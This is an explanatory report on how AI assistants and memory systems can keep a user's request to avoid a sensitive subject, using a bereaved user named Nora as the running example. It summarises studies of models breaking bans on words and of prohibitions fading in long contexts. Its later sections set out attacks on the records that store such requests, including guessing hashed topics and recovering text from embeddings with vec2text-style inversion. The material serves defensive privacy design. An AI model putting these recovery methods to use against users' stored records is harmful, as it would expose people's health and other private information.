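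A language model can also apply the line to text that shares no words with it. If the clinic writes to offer "support after your loss", the model can infer what the letter is about. The filter that Saleh and colleagues tested would miss the letter because it compares exact text. But the model can only make connections from the information it has, so it can't recognize that the day in October calls for care unless the record gives the due date. Protecting Nora better therefore means recording more about her.

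### What can go wrong in storage

The software could insert the boundary into every chat, or it could retrieve it like any other memory, only when it seems relevant. The second design is risky because a search might return the old note about October without the boundary.

Some test cases in *Memory Tax* show that even retrieving the request may not be enough. In these cases the model chose one of four replies, and its prompt told it to use the retrieved excerpts to personalise the answer. One system used plain retrieval, which searches unedited pieces of old chats. For the user who had retracted a liking for science documentaries, it found both the request to forget and the earlier reply that the request was meant to retract, which began "Since you enjoy science documentaries". The model recommended *Cosmos* and gave the user's love of science documentaries as the reason. With MAGMA's rule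 against recommending them, the model chose the comedy *Ted Lasso*.

The results were reversed for the antique maps. The plain system retrieved the request to forget them and the assistant's promise to do so, and the model suggested flea markets in Lisbon and paper-art stalls in Kyoto. With MAGMA's notes, which restated the hobby alongside the request, the model recommended maps that "would fit perfectly with your collection".

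So neither system was reliably better. In both failures, the model had received a separate statement of the fact as well as the request, while in both successes it had received only the request or a rule made from it. *Memory Tax* chose these cases as illustrations, so they give no failure rates, but they do suggest that an exact record works best when the software has erased the information behind it. For example, "Do not mention the pregnancy" should work better if "User is pregnant, due in October" has been deleted.

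The software can also damage the boundary while saving it. *Memory Tax* traced a sample of facts from conversations into several memory systems. MemoryOS kept 98.4% of them intact, PlugMem 79.6% and Memory-R2 72.6%. In one case, the date a backpack arrived, 20 January, was saved as the date the user started using it. A similar error could remove a boundary's exception for Nora's own questions, or even the word "not". A provider can avoid this by saving the approved wording in a separate field that the summarising software never edits.

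### Whether naming the subject backfires

People who try not to think of a white bear often think of it more, which psychologists call ironic rebound. An exact record might have a similar effect on a model, because it puts the unwanted word in the model's context in every chat.

Two separate effects could be at work. Let $p_{\text{ban}}$ be the probability that the model uses a word after reading an instruction not to, $p_{\text{named}}$ the probability after reading the word without a ban, and $p_{\text{absent}}$ the probability when the word has not appeared. Then

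$$\log\frac{p_{\text{ban}}}{p_{\text{absent}}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{named}}}{p_{\text{absent}}} + \log\frac{p_{\text{ban}}}{p_{\text{named}}}.$$

The first term on the right is the effect of having read the word. It is usually positive, since language models tend to reuse words from their context. The second term is the effect of the ban itself, and it is positive only if the ban backfires.

The quantity that matters to Nora depends on the chat. If she asks for help with a spreadsheet, nothing else would have brought up pregnancy, so the whole left-hand side matters. If the assistant is reading the clinic's letter, pregnancy is already in the context, so only the second term matters.

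Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for rebound in nine open models. Their dataset, ReboundBench, has 5,000 prompts built from a template. One prompt asks for a text about farm animals, adds "Do not mention sheep", and continues with a sentence about cows and pigs. The filler after the ban ranged from nothing to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Mann and colleagues then measured the probability of the banned word coming next. For a filler length $\ell$, their measure of rebound is

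$$\Delta(\ell) = \log_2 p(\text{banned word} \mid \ell) - \mu_{\text{base}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the average of the same logarithm over the longest 5% of fillers. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and repetitive filler, the measure peaked at 5.9 bits, which makes the word about 60 times as probable as at the baseline. Filler related to the topic generally produced more rebound than repetitive filler.

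This baseline can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of having read the word. Every prompt behind it contains both, and only the distance from them changes. A model is more likely to repeat a word it has just read than one it read a thousand tokens ago, whether or not anyone has banned it. In the eight models with clear rebound, the measure fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the fillers, as one would expect if recent reading were the only cause. Mann and colleagues also had a neutral condition without the instruction, but the template names the word only in the instruction, so this condition removed the word too. They would have needed prompts that mention the word in the same place without forbidding it.

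The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which showed little rebound and sometimes the reverse. Mann and colleagues suspect its training on synthetic data or its architecture is the reason. The other models included GPT-2 Small, from 2019, and several without training in following instructions. A model without that training is unlikely to treat "Do not mention sheep" as a command. But the lack of training can't fully explain the rebound, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct has that training and still showed it.

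Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, made a more direct comparison by asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same 2,500 questions with and without a ban on the expected answer. For example, the model had to complete "The capital of France is" without using the word "Paris". It broke the ban in 5% of samples when it had been unlikely to give the word without the ban, and in 44% when the word's probability had been at least 80%.

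Here too the word appears only in the ban, so the comparison measures the combined effect of naming the word and forbidding it. The ban usually lowered the word's probability, but raised it in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes, or about one question in six overall. In the other failures the ban was too weak, either lowering the probability too little or hardly changing it.

The failure rate is highest on questions whose correct answer is the banned word. For Nora, the equivalent would be asking the assistant what happened in May, and in that case she might well want to be told. A chat about curtains is closer to the questions with the 5% failure rate, though both conversations are very different from a quiz with one-word answers.

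### What remains inside the model

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) provides the missing comparison. The two Yale researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone or with one of several additions, such as an instruction to include a white bear or an instruction not to mention one. They trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from the model's internal activity whether a concept is present, and compared the scores across 17 concepts.

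Halfway through the model's layers, the average score was 0.26 when the prompt did not name the concept, 0.83 when it banned the concept and 0.90 when it asked for the concept. The scores usually fell in this order. In terms of the equation, reading the word therefore had a large effect, and the ban had a small effect in the intended direction. However, probes measure internal activity rather than the probability of a word.

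The exceptions included an early layer, where the ban scored 0.67 and the request to include the concept scored 0.37 when the probe used only the last token of the prompt. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not consistently find the stronger human effect, in which suppressing a thought makes it more accessible than mentioning it would.

A probe that reads the whole prompt will pick up a word that is in it, which explains some of the gap between banned and absent concepts. But the concept stayed detectable when the ban only described it, as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". A euphemism may therefore not solve the problem. Given a record such as "Do not mention what happened in May", the model would either be unable to recognise the subject or infer what the phrase means.

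The effect on the written answers was much smaller. Their similarity to the banned concept was 0.275 with no instruction, 0.284 with a ban and 0.395 when the prompt asked for the concept. Answers written under a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, scored 0.299, higher than those under the direct ban. That comparison is uneven, though, because a check had removed any direct-ban answers that named the concept, while 12.3% of the unrelated-ban answers named it.

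The same check affects the most encouraging result, that no answer under a ban named the concept. There were 408 answers without an instruction but only 375 with a direct ban. If the 33 missing answers all named the concept, the model broke the ban about 8% of the time. It named the concept in 10% of answers without an instruction, so the ban may have had very little effect on this small model.

Even when the model avoided the word, it sometimes stayed close to the subject. When told not to mention self-harm, it often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. An assistant that answered Nora this way would avoid "miscarriage" but write about coping with loss, much like the one that kept recommending books on grief.

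### Newer and larger models

These three studies used small or older models, so they are weak evidence about the assistants people use in late 2026. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a white-bear test on Claude. When the researchers told Claude not to think about a concept, the concept appeared in its internal activity less than when they told Claude to think about it, but much more than when they never mentioned it. The Yale study found the same order. The words "damn" and "failure" also often appeared beside the forbidden concept.

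Anthropic's measure is closer to Nora's concern than a probe is. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the method finds, for each word, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say the word now or later, averaged over many texts. So banning a concept leaves the model somewhat more likely to say it than if the concept had never been mentioned, though the model may still not say it. In an introspection test described in Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, models copied out a sentence while researchers told them to think, or not to think, about something like aquariums. They wrote the same sentence either way. But a conversation about holiday plans would give them many chances to mention the subject, which copying a sentence does not.

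The length of the chat may matter more. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models on eight formatting rules given near the start of a technical conversation, checking a reply between 5 and 25 turns in. Some rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and others banned something, such as bullet points. In trials with a lot of extra text in the context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the bullet-point ban 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included the incident number.

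Prohibitions faded in this way in three of the four models for which Gamage had detailed data. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost none of the rules in 363 trials. Across the models, the amount of text in the context predicted failures, and the number of turns added almost nothing to that prediction. A long chain of emails could therefore weaken Nora's boundary as much as a long conversation.

These rates don't carry over to a subject like pregnancy, which comes up only in some chats, whereas models fall into using bullet points in almost any long answer. Repeating the rules before compliance had dropped too far restored it, and that remedy probably would work for a subject too. An assistant's software could put the boundary next to each new message instead of only at the start of the chat. This fits BEMULA's results for requests to forget, where a model with the whole transcript, including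 the request, still often revealed the fact.

Another option is to reword the prohibition as a requirement, such as "Talk about family plans only when Nora raises them." Mann and colleagues and Rana both suggest positive wording, but neither tested it, and Gamage's results offer only weak support. A model can satisfy "include the incident number" by writing one string, but the instruction about family plans still requires it to hold something back, so it may lose its effect just as a ban does.

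### Keeping the record away from the model that replies

The model that writes the replies doesn't need access to the record. A separate filter can store the line about Nora's pregnancy and check text entering or leaving the model.

1. The software retrieves memories, old chats and emails that seem relevant to Nora's message.
2. An input filter compares each item with the record and removes those about the pregnancy.
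3. The model writes a draft from what is left.
4. An output filter compares the draft with the record. If the draft raises the subject and Nora hasn't, the software asks for another draft.

A provider could use either filter alone. They catch different things.

| | Line in the context | Input filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the replying model receives | The boundary and any old memories | Neither, if the filter finds every item | Any old memories, but not the boundary |
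| A remark based on the clinic's letter | Depends on whether the model obeys | The filter can remove the letter first | The filter can reject the draft |
| A chance question about having children | The model may hold it back | The filter cannot stop it | The filter can reject the draft |
| Hotels chosen because of the loss | The influence may remain | The filter removes most of the influence | The influence remains |
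| Extra work | A few words in every chat | A check of each retrieved item | A check of each reply, with a delay |

Another case in *Memory Tax* shows what an input filter would aim for. A user had asked the assistant to forget that they collected rare books, and later wanted tips on finding book fairs. The plain retrieval system returned old advice about hunting for rare books along with the request to forget, and the model suggested asking bookshop owners, in a tip for "fellow collectors of rare volumes". A system called Mem-T had stored the advice in general terms, such as checking out-of-the-way shelves and asking about items not on display, and with it the model gave a general tip. Mem-T is a memory system, not a filter, but the model didn't repeat the detail about rare books because it never received it.

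An input filter will miss some items, as the searches in MemCut did, because Nora never mentioned being pregnant when she asked about cheese and parental leave. A filter that removed every possible clue would also remove useful notes about food and work. An output filter has an easier task because it only has to judge whether one draft raises the subject.

The filter also avoids some of the problems with a line in the context. It rereads the record for every draft, so the instruction can't get lost in a long chat. If the filter is a language model, the word "pregnancy" may well be active inside it, but it answers only yes or no, so the word can't slip into a reply. Rana recommends adding an output filter where a failure would be serious, but didn't test one.

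In the earlier example, an assistant had a 1% chance of touching on the subject in any conversation. A filter that caught nine out of ten slips would cut the chance of at least one in 200 conversations from 87% to 18%. This assumes that the filter is as good at catching slips the replying model missed as it is at catching any others. If both use the same model, they will probably miss some of the same subtle hints.

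Filters also block harmless replies. If those 200 conversations had ten replies each and the filter wrongly blocked 1% of the replies, Nora would lose 20 harmless ones. She might never know, but some of the replacements would be slower or worse. Assistants that show words as they write them would also have to wait until the filter had checked the whole draft, or risk showing the remark before removing it.

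If the software rejects a draft for mentioning her pregnancy and gives the model that reason, the subject is back in the context that the filter was meant to keep clear. If it gives no reason, the model may write the same thing again. The software could instead cut the offending sentence, which works for an aside about baby names but not when the rest of the reply depends on that sentence.

Both filters also need to allow the subject when the user raises it. In November, when Nora asks about the doctor's form, the input filter has to let her dates through and the output filter has to let the model use them. A filter that checked only for the subject would block the answer she asked for, so each filter must check her message as well as the record and determine whether she is raising the subject or only asking about something related.

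## Hashed and encoded records

A filter can keep Nora's boundary away from the model that writes the replies, but the filter still has to store it. If it stores the line "Do not mention my pregnancy", anyone who gets into its files can read about the pregnancy. The provider could store a code instead of the words.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits whether the text is one word or a whole book. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to run the function backwards. A hashed record is a suppression record that holds such a code instead of the text.

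### Matching an email address

Suppose the baby shop keeps its suppression list as codes and then buys a new address. The address and code below come from *Working with the data*, a technical guide by CalPrivacy, California's privacy regulator.

1. **Normalise.** The software puts `Anna.Smith@Domain.com` into a standard form, `anna.smith@domain.com`.
2. **Hash.** It computes the code of the standard form, which is `KA18MT/ph6IHYjzT9zwETySDQyvSh87YuoSBpOQtkhE=`.
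3. **Compare.** It looks for this code on the suppression list.
4. **Discard.** If the code is there, the shop discards the address it has just bought. If not, the shop may write to it.

Without the first step, a capital letter would produce an unrelated code, and the shop would write to someone who had opted out. The shop never has to turn a code back into an address.

### California's deletion platform

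California uses this method on a large scale. Its Delete Act of 2023 led to the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened to the public on 1 January 2026. A Californian fills in one form, and DROP passes the request to every registered data broker. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), more than 325,000 people had signed up by July, and over 600 brokers were active.

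Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to download the requests at least once every 45 days. Four of the six lists contain codes of a single identifier: an email address, a phone number, or the advertising number of a phone or television. The other two combine a person's name with other details. For a first name, last name, date of birth and ZIP code, the software hashes each part separately, joins the four codes and hashes the result. The broker does the same with its own records and looks for matches.

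The normalising rules are detailed but still miss some matches. They turn "Juan Pablo" into "juanpablo" and cut a phone number to its last ten digits. But they leave dots and plus signs in email addresses, so `anna.smith+baby@domain.com` would not match the code above, even if both addresses deliver to the same inbox. If Nora moved house, her new ZIP code would change the whole combined code.

When a broker finds a match, it must delete the person's data, including anything it has inferred about them, except data that the law exempts. If several people share the identifier, as a family might share a phone number, the broker must stop selling their data but need not delete it. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism* then requires the broker to keep the minimum it needs to honor the request in future. A broker that finds no match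 for Nora must still keep the downloaded list, which includes her code, and check newly collected records against it before selling or sharing them.

CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* says that some people call this a suppression list, and that brokers don't have to use the state's codes for it. A broker that has deleted Nora's profile may therefore keep her email address in plain text, as long as it uses the address for nothing else. Hashing protects the list on its way to the broker, but the records the broker keeps may not be hashed.

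### Why a code is easy to guess

Anyone can compute a plain hash without a key, so an attacker who can't reverse one can still hash every likely input and look for a match. CalPrivacy tells the public that hashing is "a form of encryption", which is misleading because encrypted text stays unreadable without a key.

Suppose a provider stores Nora's boundary as the hash of one topic, and an attacker who has stolen her record $h$ makes a list $T$ of 50,000 topics that people might want to avoid. The attacker hashes them all and finds

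$$\{\,t \in T : H(t) = h\,\}.$$

An attacker can hash a list of possible topics and compare the results with the stored hash. If the user's subject is "miscarriage" and that word is on the list, the attacker will find a match. Aviel Rubin, a computer scientist who advised the FTC in 2004, estimated that a standard desktop computer could hash millions of email addresses in seconds. At that rate, fifty thousand topics would take a fraction of a second.

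The code's 256-bit length gives no protection here, because identifying one topic out of 50,000 takes only $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits of information, and fewer if some topics are much more common than others.

Phone numbers have the same weakness. *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), by FTC staff, cites a 2012 demonstration that someone could recover a hashed Social Security number, which has nine digits, in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee, and says it now takes seconds. A ten-digit phone number has at most ten times as many possibilities. DROP's combined codes are harder to guess without other information, but someone who already knows a person's name and ZIP code needs to try only about 29,000 dates of birth to cover 80 years. A match would reveal both the person's date of birth and that they had made a request.

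The FTC staff also warned that a code can do harm even if nobody reverses it, because it still identifies someone. The agency alleged that BetterHelp, a counselling service, sent hashed email addresses to Facebook, knowing that Facebook would match them to its own users. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target advertising. If topics are hashed, everyone who bars "miscarriage" has the same code. If one of them publicly mentions what she barred, anyone with the file can identify the others.

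### Salts and secret keys

A salt is a random string that the software adds to a text before hashing it. If each user has a different salt, "miscarriage" produces a different code in every account, so an attacker can no longer hash the topics once and read everyone's records. But the software has to store the salt beside the code to check new text, so an attacker who steals both can still test 50,000 guesses against Nora's record.

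A secret key is also a random string, but the software uses the same key for many records and stores it separately. Without the key, a thief can't compute the code for any guess. Saleh and colleagues used a keyed code in the filter they tested for keeping deleted items out of memory.

The table assumes a million users with one barred topic each.

| Record | Hashes needed to read Nora's | Hashes needed to read everyone's | Who can test guesses |
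|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | 50,000 | 50,000 | Anyone with the record |
| Hash with a personal salt | 50,000 | 50 billion | Anyone with the record and the salt |
| Hash with one secret key | 50,000, but only with the key | 50,000, but only with the key | Anyone with the record and the key, or anyone who can submit text to the filter and see the result |

Even 50 billion hashes would take only about 14 hours at a million a second. The provider could use a deliberately slow hash function, as websites do for passwords. If each hash took a tenth of a second, reading everyone's records would take about 158 years, but reading Nora's would take under an hour and a half. The filter would also take about a minute to check every phrase of up to three words in a 200-word reply, because it would have to compute 597 hashes.

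A secret key improves protection if a thief copies the database but not the key. It does little against provider staff who can use both, or against an intruder who controls the running server, because anyone who can operate the filter can find out what it blocks. A court could also order the provider to test a particular topic.

Neither a separate salt for each request nor a secret key suits DROP very well. With separate salts, a broker would not know which salt belonged with which of its records, so it would have to try every salt on every record. For ten million records and 325,000 requests, that means over three trillion hashes instead of ten million. A secret key would have to go to every broker, and brokers are the companies it was supposed to protect the list from.

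### The registry that the FTC rejected

The FTC had examined this problem twenty years earlier, when it advised Congress against a national "Do Not Email" registry. Some technology firms it consulted suggested storing the addresses as hashes. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) explains why this would not have stopped spammers from using the registry to find working addresses.

Under the hashed design, a marketer would hash its mailing list and send the codes to the FTC. The FTC would remove those on the register and return the rest. An honest marketer would then write only to the remaining addresses. A spammer would compare the two lists and learn from the missing codes which addresses were real and in use. Giving marketers the hashed register to check for themselves would have been no better. Edward Felten, another of the FTC's advisers, considered that roughly equivalent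 to letting them look up any address in a central database.

The FTC also considered planting secret addresses in the register, so that any message to them would reveal misuse. To work, these had to be addresses that no spammer would already have or guess, so they would not catch a spammer who used the register only to check addresses already in hand.

The head of an email industry group told the FTC that no technical solution was possible, because "you have to tell me who not to mail it to". The agency warned in its press release that the register would become the "National Do Spam List" (FTC, 2004).

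DROP has much the same technical weakness, but it deals with different companies. The FTC saw spammers' ability to hide their identities as a major obstacle to enforcement, whereas California's brokers must register, pay $6,000 a year and report what they did with each request. They may use the codes only to comply with the Act, may not sell them, and can be fined $200 per person per day for missing a download. These rules probably protect Californians more than the hashing does, at least from brokers that want to stay in business.

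### Whether a code is still personal data

A provider might hope that European data-protection law doesn't apply to a hashed record. The CJEU considered coded data in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB had replaced the commenters' names with random codes that only it could link back to them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

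According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. If the coding effectively prevents a recipient from identifying the people concerned, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so the court considered the data from the SRB's position at that time. The SRB knew who the commenters were, and it made no difference whether Deloitte, the recipient, could identify them.

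The case arose under the data-protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that these define personal data in the same way as the GDPR. The case still offers Nora's provider little help, because the SRB's codes hid who had written a comment. A hashed boundary hides only the subject to be avoided, and the provider keeps it in Nora's account, so the provider knows whom the record concerns. If the provider can also test "miscarriage" against the hash in a fraction of a second, the hash is probably health data too, given the CJEU's view in *Lindenapotheke* that data are health data if someone can deduce a person's health from them. No court seems to have ruled on this.

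If the provider hired another company to run the filter and sent it codes without names or keys, the ruling could mean that company isn't handling personal data. The provider would still have to tell Nora about the company.

FTC staff take a stricter view than the CJEU of what "anonymous" means. They consider data anonymous only if nobody can ever associate it with a person again. The CJEU's test depends on who has the data and what other information they have. A company that operates in both places and calls its hashed records anonymous could therefore meet the CJEU's test in some cases and still mislead its American customers.

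### Why hashing suits addresses better than subjects

Hashed addresses and hashed subjects are both vulnerable to guessing, but a hashed subject also often fails to help the assistant avoid that subject. "Miscarriage" and "when I lost the baby" produce unrelated codes, and so do "miscarriage" and "miscarriages". People can describe a loss in any words, whereas email addresses have a standard form because computers have to deliver messages to them.

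The provider could store many codes, one for each phrase it can think of. That would catch more mentions but also give an attacker more codes to match, and the clinic could still use a phrase the provider hadn't anticipated, such as "after the events of the spring". A longer, more personal phrase would be hard to guess but would rarely recur in exactly those words. A hashed phrase works as a filter only if someone is likely to write it again, which usually means an attacker is likely to guess it.

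Another solution is to have a language model normalise each passage by assigning it a label from a fixed list, such as "pregnancy loss", and then hash the label. The clinic's letter and Nora's own words then produce the same code. But the fixed list also gives an attacker every label to try, so they no longer have to compile their own list of guesses.

Hashing suits some of the details in Nora's record. The name Iris is a single word, so the software can look for it by hashing each word of a draft, though it would also block advice on planting irises if it removed plural endings. The clinic's email address suits hashing better, because an input filter could use its hash to block every email from the clinic, however the email described the loss. The filter would also block a reminder about a cervical screening test, and an attacker could identify the clinic by hashing the addresses of all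 the clinics in the area. Her date in October is the easiest detail to recover from its hash, because a year has only 366 possible dates.

### Matching by meaning

A filter can catch different wordings by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for example, gives each text 1,536 numbers. Many memory systems already search this way, so a provider could build a filter from parts it has.

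The filter stores the embedding $\mathbf{r}$ of the barred subject. For each passage $x$ it computes an embedding $e(x)$ and measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(x) = \frac{e(x) \cdot \mathbf{r}}{\|e(x)\|\,\|\mathbf{r}\|}.$$

It blocks the passage if the similarity is above a threshold. "When I lost the baby" should score fairly high against "miscarriage" even though they have no words in common. A message about a friend's pregnancy may also score high, because the embedding mostly reflects the topic, not whose pregnancy it is. Raising the threshold blocks less of the friend's news but lets through more about the subject Nora wants to avoid.

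An embedding gives an attacker more information than a hash does, even though it looks even less readable. An attacker who guesses a hash wrong learns only that the guess was wrong, whereas a wrong guess at an embedding has a similarity score, so the attacker can tell whether the next guess is closer.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Researchers have developed this into a method for reading embeddings. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the work back to Song and Raghunathan, who recovered the words of a text but not their order. In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which reconstructs whole sentences in two stages. The first model generates a guess at the text from the target embedding. The second model takes the guess, its embedding and the target embedding, and revises the guess to bring the two embeddings closer, repeating this several times if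 needed. In the best setting that Morris and colleagues reported, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word.

That figure comes from an early system tested under favorable conditions. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text on newer commercial models and allowed it up to five revisions. They tested 800 short texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the percentage of texts the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and spaces at the ends.

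| Type of text | GTR-base (older open model) | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and instructions about health | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| The same instructions, reworded | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |

Nora's line "Do not mention my pregnancy, the due date or the name Iris unless I ask." has 72 characters, which is within the range tested. Health texts were the easiest to recover, perhaps because many follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...". Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack with a meaningless embedding for comparison, so the attacking model may have succeeded partly by guessing common questions. They also trained each attack only once.

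However, an attacker needs much less than an exact match. A reconstruction that reads "Don't talk about my pregnancy or the name Irene" would fail the test but reveal the loss almost as well. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered a sensitive fact or a name. For OpenAI's model, reconstructions of health texts scored an average of 97.9 out of 100 on an automatic measure of how similar their meaning was to the originals.

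Training the attack on OpenAI's embeddings took about 60 hours on five professional graphics cards. Some newer methods need less. ZSInvert (2025) needs no special training. It uses an ordinary language model to write candidate sentences and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. Zero2Text (2026) also works without training and needs no leaked examples from the victim. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) surveys six attacks, including vec2text.

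Every attack in the survey requires either access to the embedding model or some leaked texts with their embeddings. A provider could therefore keep its model private, which helps, but a small leak may be enough for an attacker. An attack called TEIA reconstructed text after training on a small set of leaked pairs, without using the victim's model. The reconstructions were rough, scoring 0.22 out of 1 for overlap with the original wording on one dataset with OpenAI embeddings.

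A provider that uses a commercial model and hides its name gets less protection. Raelijohn and colleagues found that they could often tell which of several known models a search system used by sending it odd queries, such as random letters, and looking at which documents came back. They assumed the attacker had the same documents as the system, but an attacker would not have the documents in Nora's private memory.

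Some defences add noise to the embedding. *TextCrafter* (2025) defines the task as making the text hard to recover while keeping the altered embedding close to the original and just as useful for its intended purpose. This compromise is sensible for most purposes, but the filter uses Nora's record to determine whether a passage concerns her pregnancy, which is also what an attacker wants to know. The noise might hide the name Iris or the wording of Nora's request. But if the filter still recognises passages about pregnancy, an attacker with the altered embedding can use it to recognise them too.

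### The guess-testing limit

The same reasoning applies to any recogniser, meaning any program that takes a text and reports whether it touches the barred subject. Anyone who can freely run a recogniser can test guesses by feeding it topics and seeing which ones it flags. This works whether the program contains a hash, an embedding or a language model with an encrypted instruction.

A limit on the number of checks does little to stop an attacker if the filter judges whole drafts, because the attacker can put 1,000 topics into a single text. Fifty such texts cover all 50,000 topics, so the attacker needs at most 50 tests to find the one that gets blocked. The attacker then splits that text in half, tests one half to learn which contains the subject, and repeats. This takes ten more tests, for a total of at most 60. If Nora sends 30 messages a day and the filter checks 20 memories and one draft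 for each, her own use requires 630 checks a day, so the limit would have to be far above 60.

So the design of the code matters less than who can run the recogniser and see its answers. Three other designs are meant to restrict this access.

**User-held keys.** Nora's phone could encrypt the record and keep the key, leaving only the encrypted version with the provider. A thief who copied the provider's database or an employee who browsed it would get nothing useful. Nora could also make the record unreadable at once, even in old backups, by destroying the key. But if the filter runs on the provider's server, the phone has to send the key whenever she starts a chat. While the server has the key, the provider can test guesses or read the record. If she loses the phone and has no copy of the key, the filter can no longer read the record, and the assistant may raise the subject again.

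**Private set intersection** is a family of cryptographic methods that let two parties find the items their lists share without showing each other the lists. In a simple version, the phone has a barred term $s$ and a secret number $a$, and the server has a set of terms $t$ and a secret number $b$. Both parties work in a number system where raising a number to a power is easy but undoing it is hard.

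1. The phone sends $H(s)^a$. The server can't test guesses against this because it doesn't know $a$.
2. The server returns $(H(s)^a)^b$, along with $H(t)^b$ for each of its terms.
3. The phone raises each $H(t)^b$ to the power $a$ and compares the results, since

$$(H(t)^b)^a = (H(s)^a)^b \quad \text{when } t = s.$$

Only the phone receives the match result. Nora mostly doesn't need this protection, because the terms on the server come from her own letters and chats, which her phone is allowed to read anyway. The method also compares exact terms, so it would miss "when I lost the baby" unless both sides first agreed on labels.

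The method would make more sense for a register such as DROP. A broker could learn which of its records matched without downloading everyone's codes, and the state could count how many records the broker checked. The broker could still include invented phone numbers to see which ones matched, but it would have to do so through the state's system, where an unusual number of records might attract attention. At present it can test as many as it likes on its own computers.

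With on-device matching, the phone holds the record and runs the filter, so the provider never receives the record or a key. The phone can match by meaning using a small language model, and it can keep the boundary in plain words that Nora can correct. Anyone who can unlock the phone can read the record, but the provider can't run the recogniser directly.

The provider could still test guesses by sending drafts about particular subjects and seeing which ones the phone rejects. To avoid this, the phone could request three drafts every time and show Nora the first one that passes. That would roughly triple the computation needed to write replies, and all three drafts might fail because they answer the same question.

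Even this method leaks a little information. To answer Nora's next message, the model needs the draft she has just read, so the phone has to send the provider a record of which of the three it showed her. If the phone regularly skips the first draft when it mentions children, and hardly ever does otherwise, the provider could work out the subject after enough chats. The phone could hide the pattern by sometimes choosing a later draft at random, but Nora would then sometimes get a worse answer.

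## Category-level records

A provider can also protect Nora by keeping a category-level record, which names only a broad class that contains the subject. Her account would hold "Avoid health matters" instead of "Do not mention my pregnancy". Nora can still read the line and correct it. A stranger who reads it learns only that she doesn't want to hear about some health topic, which could be a miscarriage or her cholesterol.

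The line no longer shows which health matters she minds, so the assistant has to avoid all of them. The line also doesn't cover the name Iris or questions about having children, because she minds those too but they aren't health matters.

### One user's choice and a rule for everyone

Choosing a category for herself creates a record about Nora, unlike a category the provider applies to every account. Google takes the provider-wide approach in advertising. It restricts what it calls sensitive interest categories in personalised adverts, partly on the principle that advertisers shouldn't exploit people's difficulties. The trade site PPC Land lists 21 of these categories, including health, abuse and trauma, and relationship hardships.

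### Adverts after a stillbirth

Other advertising controls depend on what each user chooses, and Gillian Brockell's experience in 2018 shows why people want them. Brockell, a video editor at the Washington Post, was 32 weeks pregnant when her son died. The Mighty's *Woman's Open Letter After Her Son's Stillbirth* (2018) reproduces her letter to technology companies about the adverts that followed. She kept seeing adverts for maternity clothes, and when she hid them as not relevant to her, she started getting adverts for nursing bras and strollers. She concluded that the software had treated her answer as a sign that the baby had arrived safely. Experian, a credit-reporting company, then emailed her to "finish registering" the baby for credit tracking.

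Rob Goldman, who ran advertising at Facebook, apologised and pointed Brockell to a setting that could block adverts about parenting. The setting covered only two other topics, alcohol and pets. Brockell told BuzzFeed News, in *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*, that it was needlessly complicated to find. After she blocked parenting adverts, Facebook showed her an advert about adoption.

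Brockell wanted the companies to stop the parenting adverts without her having to change a setting. They had worked out from her posts that she was pregnant, so she thought they could also respond to a word like "stillbirth". This would spare grieving people a search through menus. But the software would have to detect the loss and mark the account, creating a record that reveals more than "no parenting adverts" and that the user never asked for.

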